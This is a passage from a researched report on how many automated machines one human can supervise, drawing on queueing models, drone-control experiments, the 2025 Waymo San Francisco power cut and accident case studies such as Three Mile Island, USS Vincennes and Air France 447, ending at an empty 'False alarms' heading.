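There is better evidence that busy people take longer to turn to the next problem. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had 74 people supervise a mixed fleet of simulated vehicles. Higher utilisation was associated with longer waits caused by operators' inefficient attention, and a computer simulation reproduced the results more accurately when it included this link. In a real control room, waits may therefore rise faster than the simple queue model predicts. A company could reasonably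 plan for 70% utilisation to leave a margin, but 70% is not a known boundary between safe and dangerous workloads.

### Choosing among too many tasks

Unlike the operator in a simple queue, who answers requests in order, a real supervisor can choose which to answer first, and some requests matter more than others. Sheridan and Tulga, in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, turned this choice into a game in which blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline. Each block represented a task, with its height showing the task's importance and its width the work left to do. Players worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor level with it, and earned nothing for blocks that reached the deadline unfinished.

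Three people played for 400 seconds under each set of conditions. In the basic version, a new block appeared in each of three rows every 20 seconds on average. Each block needed 5 seconds of work and reached the deadline 50 seconds after it appeared. At these settings, the work would take up about 75% of a player's time. The table shows how the players did in this version and in three harder ones.

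| Version | Work as a share of the time | Share of the available value earned |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75% | 93% |
| Deadline after 20 seconds | 75% | 89% |
| Blocks arrive a third more often | 100% | 80% |
| Each block takes twice as long | 150% | 65% |

Shortening the deadlines did much less harm than adding work. Players still earned 93% of the value at a load of 75%, with no sign of a collapse just above 70%. But with only three players and a simple task, these results are weak evidence of where a professional's limit lies.

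The players chose well. A computer program that calculated the best order for the blocks on the screen earned only slightly more than they did. The program tended to do better when it gave a little less weight to later steps in its plan. When it planned far ahead, it sometimes handled an unimportant block that was about to expire and left an important one for afterwards. If another important block then appeared, it had time for only one of the two important blocks.

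Sheridan and Tulga concluded that people who have too much to do and keep getting new tasks should mostly do the most important task first, even if another is due sooner. An operator with several stopped robotaxis would help the one blocking a fire engine before the one about to miss a pick-up.

In later work with the same game, players also rated their workload. *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) reports that ratings rose with the amount of work while players could keep up, then fell when the work increased further, as though players cared less as their results got worse. A company that asked its operators how busy they felt could therefore get the same answer from someone who was coping and someone who had given up on half the requests.

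Sheridan also describes a 1980 experiment by B. Daryanian, in which three people compared the workload of 27 versions of the game. Their judgements depended strongly on how often new blocks appeared, but not on how fast the blocks moved or how long they took to clear. Felt workload may therefore be a poor guide when requests become harder without becoming more frequent.

### How many in practice?

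Armed forces want one person to control several drones, partly because some drones needed a crew of two when the research began. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed the early experiments and estimates in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007).

| Machines | Number per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | 1, or 2 with reliable automation | Helps with navigation and cameras |
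| Combat drones | 5 | Adjusts plans and approves attacks |
| Munitions that search for targets | 8 | Sets overall goals |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | 12 | Redirects missiles in flight |

The estimated number of machines one person can supervise rises as the person does less for each one. A missile that steers and navigates by itself needs only an occasional decision about its target, so its neglect time is long. But the estimate for munitions assumes that they have abilities that did not yet exist at the time of the estimate, such as deciding among themselves which one should attack. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubt that the figures are comparable, because the studies used different definitions of "control" and automated different parts of the job.

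A person can also keep up with the machines but judge their proposals poorly. One group tested operators with four, six and eight combat drones that needed approval before acting, and chose four for its final design. Its operators had got used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and they attacked more false targets when the automation did more of the work.

Even when missiles need little help, one person can supervise only so many. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment in which people performed significantly worse and knew less about the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. They cite a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft in studies of air traffic control. They also interpret the missile results as an example of the inverted U, but a decline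 at the upper end fits almost any theory of overload.

Most of these experiments combined watching the machines with helping them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) separates the two tasks. Twenty-four people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburban setting and handed any that needed help to another operator, much as in Bogg and Birrell's experiment. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles, and their situation awareness was highest with five. Their performance did not drop significantly during brief surges to nine. With only three, they tended to micromanage and asked for interventions that the vehicles did not need.

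Nine was the largest number tested, so the limit for short surges may be higher. The poor result with three vehicles suggests that giving each supervisor fewer machines doesn't always improve supervision. That result may apply less to a real control room, where a needless intervention delays passengers and uses a colleague's time.

With AI agents, it may be unclear how many systems a person is supervising. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that such systems can gain more agents after certification. They argue that delegation between agents increases the supervisor's load and leaves less time to intervene, but they did not measure either effect. The fan-out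 formula requires a fixed number of similar machines, so it no longer applies when an agent passes work to other agents.

### When everything asks at once

A comfortable workload can quickly become unmanageable in an emergency. Suppose the operator from the earlier example supervises 20 vehicles at 50% utilisation when the traffic lights fail across the city. Each vehicle now requests help three times as often, about every 7 minutes. Together they send three requests a minute, and the operator can answer only two.

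At first, the backlog grows by about one request a minute. Stopped vehicles send no new requests, so the growth slows as more of them wait. After 15 minutes, about six have stopped. The backlog levels off when roughly 13 vehicles are running and 7 have stopped, because 13 vehicles send about as many requests as the operator can answer. Each vehicle then waits nearly three minutes before the operator starts to answer it. If the lights came back on, the operator would need about six more minutes to clear the backlog.

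This assumes that answers still take 30 seconds on average. Stress or an unfamiliar situation could slow them down. At 45 seconds per answer, only about 9 of the 20 vehicles would keep running. At 30 seconds per answer, a second operator would raise capacity to four answers a minute, which would prevent the backlog.

When a power cut puts out the lights, every vehicle has the same problem at the same time, so their requests are not independent. A planner who looked only at averages would therefore underestimate the risk of such an emergency. In normal conditions, 20 vehicles send about 10 requests in ten minutes. If each vehicle asked independently of the others, a ten-minute period with 30 or more requests would occur about once in 76 years of continuous operation, but power cuts are far more common than that.

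Large teams are especially exposed to shared causes, such as power cuts, because short waits at other times can hide how little spare capacity they have. In the simple queue, vehicles wait an average of 270 seconds for a single operator who is busy 90% of the time. If seventy operators share all the requests and are each just as busy, the average wait is about one second, because even when all seventy are occupied, one of them finishes an answer about every half second. A company could easily conclude from this that it has enough staff. But the team can answer 140 requests a minute and already receives 126. If a power cut raised requests by half, the backlog would grow by 49 a minute.

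Vehicles can also make one another's problems worse. In the example, a stopped vehicle reduces the number of requests, which limits the backlog, but on a street it may block other robotaxis, which then need help too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made this point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after robotaxis stalled in San Francisco. Operators may have to free certain vehicles before others can move, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. Smith also suggested that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

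### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo was running driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

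Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to fail. Waymo's cars have no notable problems for the first few hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to their depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to rise far above their usual level, and agents take longer to answer |
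| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to collect the car, though some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that police, firefighters or other emergency workers had moved.

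Slow answers did not cause all of the 1,593 stops. Waymo says some cars were held up by congestion or other drivers, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed an agent's help. But the company did not disclose how many requests its agents received or how long they took to reply, so outsiders can't work out how many stops were due to the backlog, or whether a typical delay was closer to three minutes or thirty.

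Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. The number of crossings therefore can't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a short burst, as Waymo's description of a "concentrated spike" suggests. Answers may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or agents may have been busy with other requests.

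CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Smith had also considered this possibility before Waymo published its account. This explanation doesn't fit the main problem Waymo describes, because a disconnected car can't add to a surge of requests. Still, some cars may have lost their connection while others waited for an answer.

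CBS News also reports 63 cases of cars stopped in junctions, some of which allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. If more than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, Waymo collected at most 63 cars. Both figures may include some of the same cars, though Waymo's also includes parked ones.

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo that evening and got through only after the mayor called personally. A Waymo manager later took responsibility for this at a City Hall hearing, where the company said its system for helping cars had been overwhelmed.

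Waymo has since introduced an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information, so they request fewer confirmations. In the formula, this second change lengthens neglect time, so the same number of agents can support more cars, but only during a power cut. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), said regulators should require proof that companies can also handle an earthquake.

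Waymo's fleet is likely to keep growing. It had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the power cut. In August 2026, the company received permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego and to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that agents answer specific questions rather than driving the cars or watching them continuously. The car can use or reject their advice. Some of the 70 belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer are available for routine questions.

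Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, far more cars than the five to seven that people monitored best in the 2025 experiment. At five to seven cars each, watching all 3,000 would take about 430 to 600 people on duty. Waymo needs only 70 because its agents respond when a car requests help, instead of watching every car. They may therefore never learn of a mistake that a car doesn't detect.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars need help. With all 3,000 cars on the road, the agents would have an average of 84 seconds per hour for each one. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents would be fully occupied when each car needed help once every 21 minutes. The cars may need help much less often, and many are parked or charging at any given time.

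The companies keep secret how often their remote operators help, which is the figure that would settle this question. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them for it, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and all seven refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey sees the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are. They also prevent anyone outside the companies from calculating the operators' utilisation or how large an emergency they could handle.

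Markey's office did obtain other details. Half of Waymo's remote agents work abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Among companies that disclosed it, the average one-way signal delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays can make remote driving dangerous, but they add almost nothing to a wait of several minutes for a free agent.

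### Too few people or too little attention?

A vehicle can wait because every operator is busy or because the person responsible hasn't noticed that it needs help. More staff would solve the first problem, but not necessarily the second. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems accounted for over seven times as much waiting as queues did. An extra operator might have noticed some of them, but a clearer display might also have helped existing staff do so.

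Waymo said that the agents in San Francisco had too many requests to answer, and did not indicate that they overlooked any. Missy Cummings, who advised the US road safety regulator, has called for companies to have backup remote operations for such failures. More agents or fewer unnecessary requests from the cars would have shortened the queue.

Attention may still have mattered higher up in the company. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests began to surge. Its managers may have seen the surge at once and hoped to get through it, or they may have taken time to realise how serious it was. The new alert would help mainly in the second case. Agents who each handle one request at a time could easily miss a citywide pattern, however many were on duty.

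Agents can also give wrong answers even when there are enough of them. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. More staff might have helped if the agent was rushing because other cars were waiting, but if the agent had plenty of time to look and still misread the scene, the company would need to improve the agent's view or training.

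## What went wrong in real emergencies?

Waymo has published only part of the record of the San Francisco power cut. Investigators of six older emergencies had instrument recordings and testimony from the people involved, which let readers compare what supervisors could see and hear with what they did. Five of the six ended in disaster. In the other, a Qantas crew landed safely after an engine blew apart.

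### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

During the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and the operators had learned not to let it fill completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than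 100. The commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut the flow.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the readings they needed were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so a lit alarm meant little even on an ordinary day.

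Overload could explain why the operators missed the open valve for the first few minutes, but it is a weaker explanation for why they missed it for two hours. They had other evidence of a leak, such as a hot pipe beyond the valve, but attributed the heat to a smaller leak they already knew about. They seem to have been attentive but wrong about what was happening, and both the light and their training supported the mistake. Managers and engineers who joined them later were also slow to recognise the damage.

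Another crew had made much the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the water level was rising, so individual carelessness is unlikely to explain the error. They shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, but neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

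### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain fired seven minutes after takeoff. The times, distances and altitudes below come from the ship's recordings, as given in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

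| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude of the airliner | On board the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Crew starts radio warnings, which get no answer |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 ft | Captain plans to fire at 20 miles. An officer suggests it may be an airliner |
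| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Captain fires two missiles |

The airliner was climbing in its assigned air corridor the whole time. The F-14 signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the receiver to the airport's distance and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner.

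The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. This is consistent with attentional narrowing, though he may have judged correctly that the boats were the more immediate danger. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, so he relied on what his officers told him. His air-warfare officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing.

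Narrowed attention doesn't explain the error of the petty officer who was the main source of those reports. He was concentrating on the aircraft, his own console showed its correct altitude, and he was shouting his reports because he feared the captain would forget the threat. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their explanation is hard to test.

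Faulty memory may also have played a part. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet just before or during the launch. The airliner had climbed past that height more than two minutes earlier and passed it again only as it fell, so some of them may have remembered a reading from after the missiles hit.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision. There is evidence for both views. The captain had announced his intention to fire before he heard of any descent, but he then held fire at 20 miles and fired only after the reports began.

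The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. The available information was therefore enough for someone to reach the right conclusion. But the aircraft was not flying towards the *Sides*, and the frigate's crew was not in a gun battle, so the comparison doesn't show that a better captain on the *Vincennes* would have held fire.

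### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can either fire at incoming missiles by itself unless an operator stops it, or wait for an operator's approval. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

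The screen showed the wrong symbol, so watching it more closely would not have helped much. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without warning its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and the communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence also found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

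*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (US Department of Defense, 2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

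After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to home in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

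The officer had either never known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. In that mode, the command to get ready, which was meant as a safeguard, became a command to fire. Having more people involved didn't prevent the error either. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all thought they were facing an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Several people are a much weaker check when they see similar false evidence than when their evidence is independent.

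The crews also trusted the system too much for an airspace where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 friendly flights. If the system misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. Two of the 11 actual engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

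### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left two co-pilots at the controls while he rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives the sequence almost second by second. The co-pilot who was flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. The other pilot noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, and soon told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. After 46 seconds a stall warning began, and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot who was flying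 applied full power and pulled the nose up again, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stopped because it depended on speed measurements that had become invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

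AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning aloud and that the cockpit did not directly display the angle at which the wings met the air. The pilots may not have heard the warning, as happened to some pilots in Dehais's simulator, or they may have heard it and not believed it. They applied full power as the warning began, which looks like a response and is slight evidence that they heard it. The recordings cannot establish what they heard, but they show that the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

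Flying reported that the investigators described the pilots as "completely surprised" and eventually unable to make sense of the situation at all. Surprise fits their behavior in the first minute well, and lack of practice may explain why they did not recover afterwards. The only stall training in the two co-pilots' records is a simulator session from when each qualified on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004.

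The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases in which A330 or A340 crews lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and none had crashed. The loss of the readings was therefore dangerous mainly in combination with what this crew did next.

### The Tempe test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. One person was on board to monitor the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

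The driver could therefore have helped only by watching the road. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and investigators found that a television show had been streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a supervisor not looking. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency" doesn't apply, because the phone was not part of her job. Inattention was still likely, because she had driven the same route in automated mode dozens of times, at night, and rarely had to intervene.

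Uber had also removed safeguards. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system. A camera recorded drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

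### Why did Qantas 32 end differently?

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 blew apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments damaged the wing, the fuel system and much of the wiring, and the cockpit screens filled with dozens of fault messages. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. They landed an hour and three-quarters after the failure, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

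| Event | Time to act | People on watch | What happened while they waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than 2 hours | 4 at first, many later | The reactor lost water |
| *Vincennes* | Nearly 4 minutes | A full combat team | A possible attacker came closer |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | A battery crew | The computer would probably have corrected itself |
| Air France 447 | Less than 4.5 minutes | 2, then 3 | The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell |
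| Tempe | 5.6 seconds | 1 | The car kept going |
| Qantas 32 | Nearly 2 hours | 5 | The aircraft kept flying |

The Qantas crew and the operators at Three Mile Island both had far more time than most of the others. The pilots could leave the fault messages for a moment without making matters worse, because the autopilot kept working and they could hold a steady altitude near the airport while they read. At Three Mile Island, however, the reactor was losing water the whole time, and the operators didn't know they needed to hurry.

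The pilots also had a direct way to check their understanding. They had heard the engine fail, so they knew roughly why so many systems were reporting faults, and before landing they tested how the aircraft handled. The reactor operators could not see into the core, and the valve light supported their mistaken theory. The pilots also chose not to follow a message telling them to move fuel between tanks, because they could not be sure that the damaged pipes would hold.

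Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one captain was being assessed and another was supervising the assessment. Together they had more than 70,000 hours of flying experience. One could fly while others read messages, calculated the landing distance or looked at the damage from the cabin. The size of the crew doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the *Vincennes* also had a large team, and its members passed along one another's mistakes instead of checking them.

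Luck mattered too. Investigators found signs that a brief fire inside a fuel tank had gone out by itself. The crew calculated that they would have only about 100 metres of runway to spare. With slightly worse damage, they could have made the same decisions and crashed.

The Qantas crew had more time, more people, more experience and a flyable aircraft, so this case alone can't show which of these made the difference. To separate them, researchers would need many similar failures in which these factors varied independently, so that some experienced crews had little time, for example. The earlier losses of airspeed on A330s and A340s come closest, since the fault and the type of aircraft were similar but the outcomes differed.

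### What accidents can't show

Accident reports cover emergencies that ended badly, so they can make a common behaviour look like a cause. Suppose 1,000 crews each face an emergency. Attention narrows in 300 of them, and 2% of those crash. Of the other 700, 1% crash. An investigator who read only the 13 crash reports would find narrowed attention in six, or nearly half. But the reports would look the same if attention narrowed in nearly half of all emergencies and made no difference to the outcome. To tell these situations apart, the investigator needs to know how often attention narrows in emergencies that end well.

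Investigators also know which cue mattered. Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments showed that people who are told how an event turned out consider that outcome more predictable than people who aren't. Anyone reading the Three Mile Island report knows to look for a leaking valve, but the operators had more than 100 alarms and a light that suggested the valve was shut. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

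Independent recordings can help investigators because they show what was on the displays at each moment. On the *Vincennes*, they showed that the crew had misremembered the aircraft's altitude. But recordings don't show what anyone was looking at. If the captain had ignored the aircraft and it had attacked, investigators could also have blamed that on his attention to the gunboats.

Attributing an accident to "human error" can be accurate and still obscure more useful explanations. Hawley traces the Patriot shootings back to training that emphasised rote drills and to inexperienced people in key positions, and notes that tests had already revealed misclassified aircraft. AVweb reports that before the Air France crash, European regulators knew ice could block airspeed tubes but had decided not to make airlines replace them. Replacing the tubes might have prevented the emergency.

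Blaming management can involve as much hindsight. The ignored memo about Davis-Besse looks damning because an accident followed, but nobody counts the warnings about accidents that never happened. Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he had a personal reason to see the shootings as predictable. But the details of his warning make it stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

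The people who write an official report may also have a stake in its findings. American officers investigated the *Vincennes* without access to Iran's evidence, and concluded that Iran shared responsibility and that no American had been culpably negligent. In warnings to the airliner, the crew had said the ship was in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters. This is a reason to be more cautious about the report's judgements of blame, though it doesn't undermine the altitude recordings, which embarrassed the Navy.

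### How often do supervisors save the day?

Successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation, so there is little data on them. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made a rough estimate for airlines. Observers had found that pilots dealt with a malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights. The world's airlines made about 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016, so pilots would have managed about 49 million malfunctions. There were 388 accidents in those years. If human error contributed to 80% of them, which is a common estimate, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

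Most of these malfunctions would probably not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing, so the estimate of how many accidents pilots prevented depends almost entirely on the share that would have. If that share is one in 1,000, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error. If it is one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two. The estimate is mainly useful as a reminder of how much of pilots' ordinary work accident reports leave out.

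Google's early self-driving tests provide more direct evidence. Test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times over about 424,000 miles, not counting their responses to failures that the cars detected themselves. When Google replayed these 69 events in a simulator without the driver's intervention, the car hit something in 13 of them, including two in which it hit a traffic cone.

By that count, 56 of the 69 interventions were unnecessary. The drivers could still have performed well, because taking over needlessly does little harm and failing to take over can kill someone. Google said its cars had not caused a collision on the road over that distance, which suggests that the drivers caught most of the dangerous errors. But even if they missed none, 13 necessary interventions are too few to rule out a true miss rate of about 20%. These drivers were also professional test drivers, as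 was the driver in Tempe.

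## Which measures protect a supervisor's attention?

The accidents call for different remedies. Fewer and clearer alarms might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but a louder alert would not have helped in Tempe, where the alert came too late. Measures can make a fault easier to notice, reduce the work, prepare the supervisor or give them more time, but each helps only if it provides what they lacked.

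### Alerts through another sense

According to the interference calculation, an alert should disrupt a visual task least when it arrives through a sense the operator isn't using. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a test of this by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter, who put 21 flight instructors in a simulator with an automated flight deck. When the automation changed what it was doing, a third of the instructors got a visual cue, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third got both. Those with only the visual cue noticed 83% of the changes, and the others noticed nearly all. Vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two for one event, and by about a second for most others.

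Each group had only seven people. Instructors sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using for something else, and the shaking of a real aircraft could mask the vibrations. A drone operator can't tell from a single buzz which of six drones needs attention, and so still has to look.

Adding a second sense to a warning doesn't always help. *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation* recounts that, in simple laboratory tasks, people detect a sound and a touch together faster than either alone. But in *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, adding sound to a visual warning shortened takeovers, while adding touch did not. A NASA summary describes the results for car warnings as inconsistent and partly dependent on whether the signals come from the same place. Sound can also fail,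 as it did for 11 of the 28 pilots in Dehais's windshear experiment.

### Fewer alarms

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. Most of the 52 or more alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island would probably have failed this test.

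The process industries also have numerical benchmarks for alarm rates. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The same page quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example.

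Ranking alarms lets the operator deal with the most urgent ones first, but the designer has to decide the ranking before knowing what will go wrong. An alarm for a hot pipe might need a low rank on most days and a high one when a valve has stuck open. Hiding low-ranked alarms is riskier, because the operator may need one of them to correct a mistaken diagnosis.

Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested how well people pick out the alarms that matter. Relevant alarms made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, and information appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how many relevant alarms people detected, but the share of relevant alarms did not. The researchers recommend defining alarms better from the start instead of blocking them after they go off, because blocking deprives operators of information. Their result doesn't show that irrelevant alarms are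 harmless, because at least 90% of alarms were irrelevant in every condition.

### False alarms

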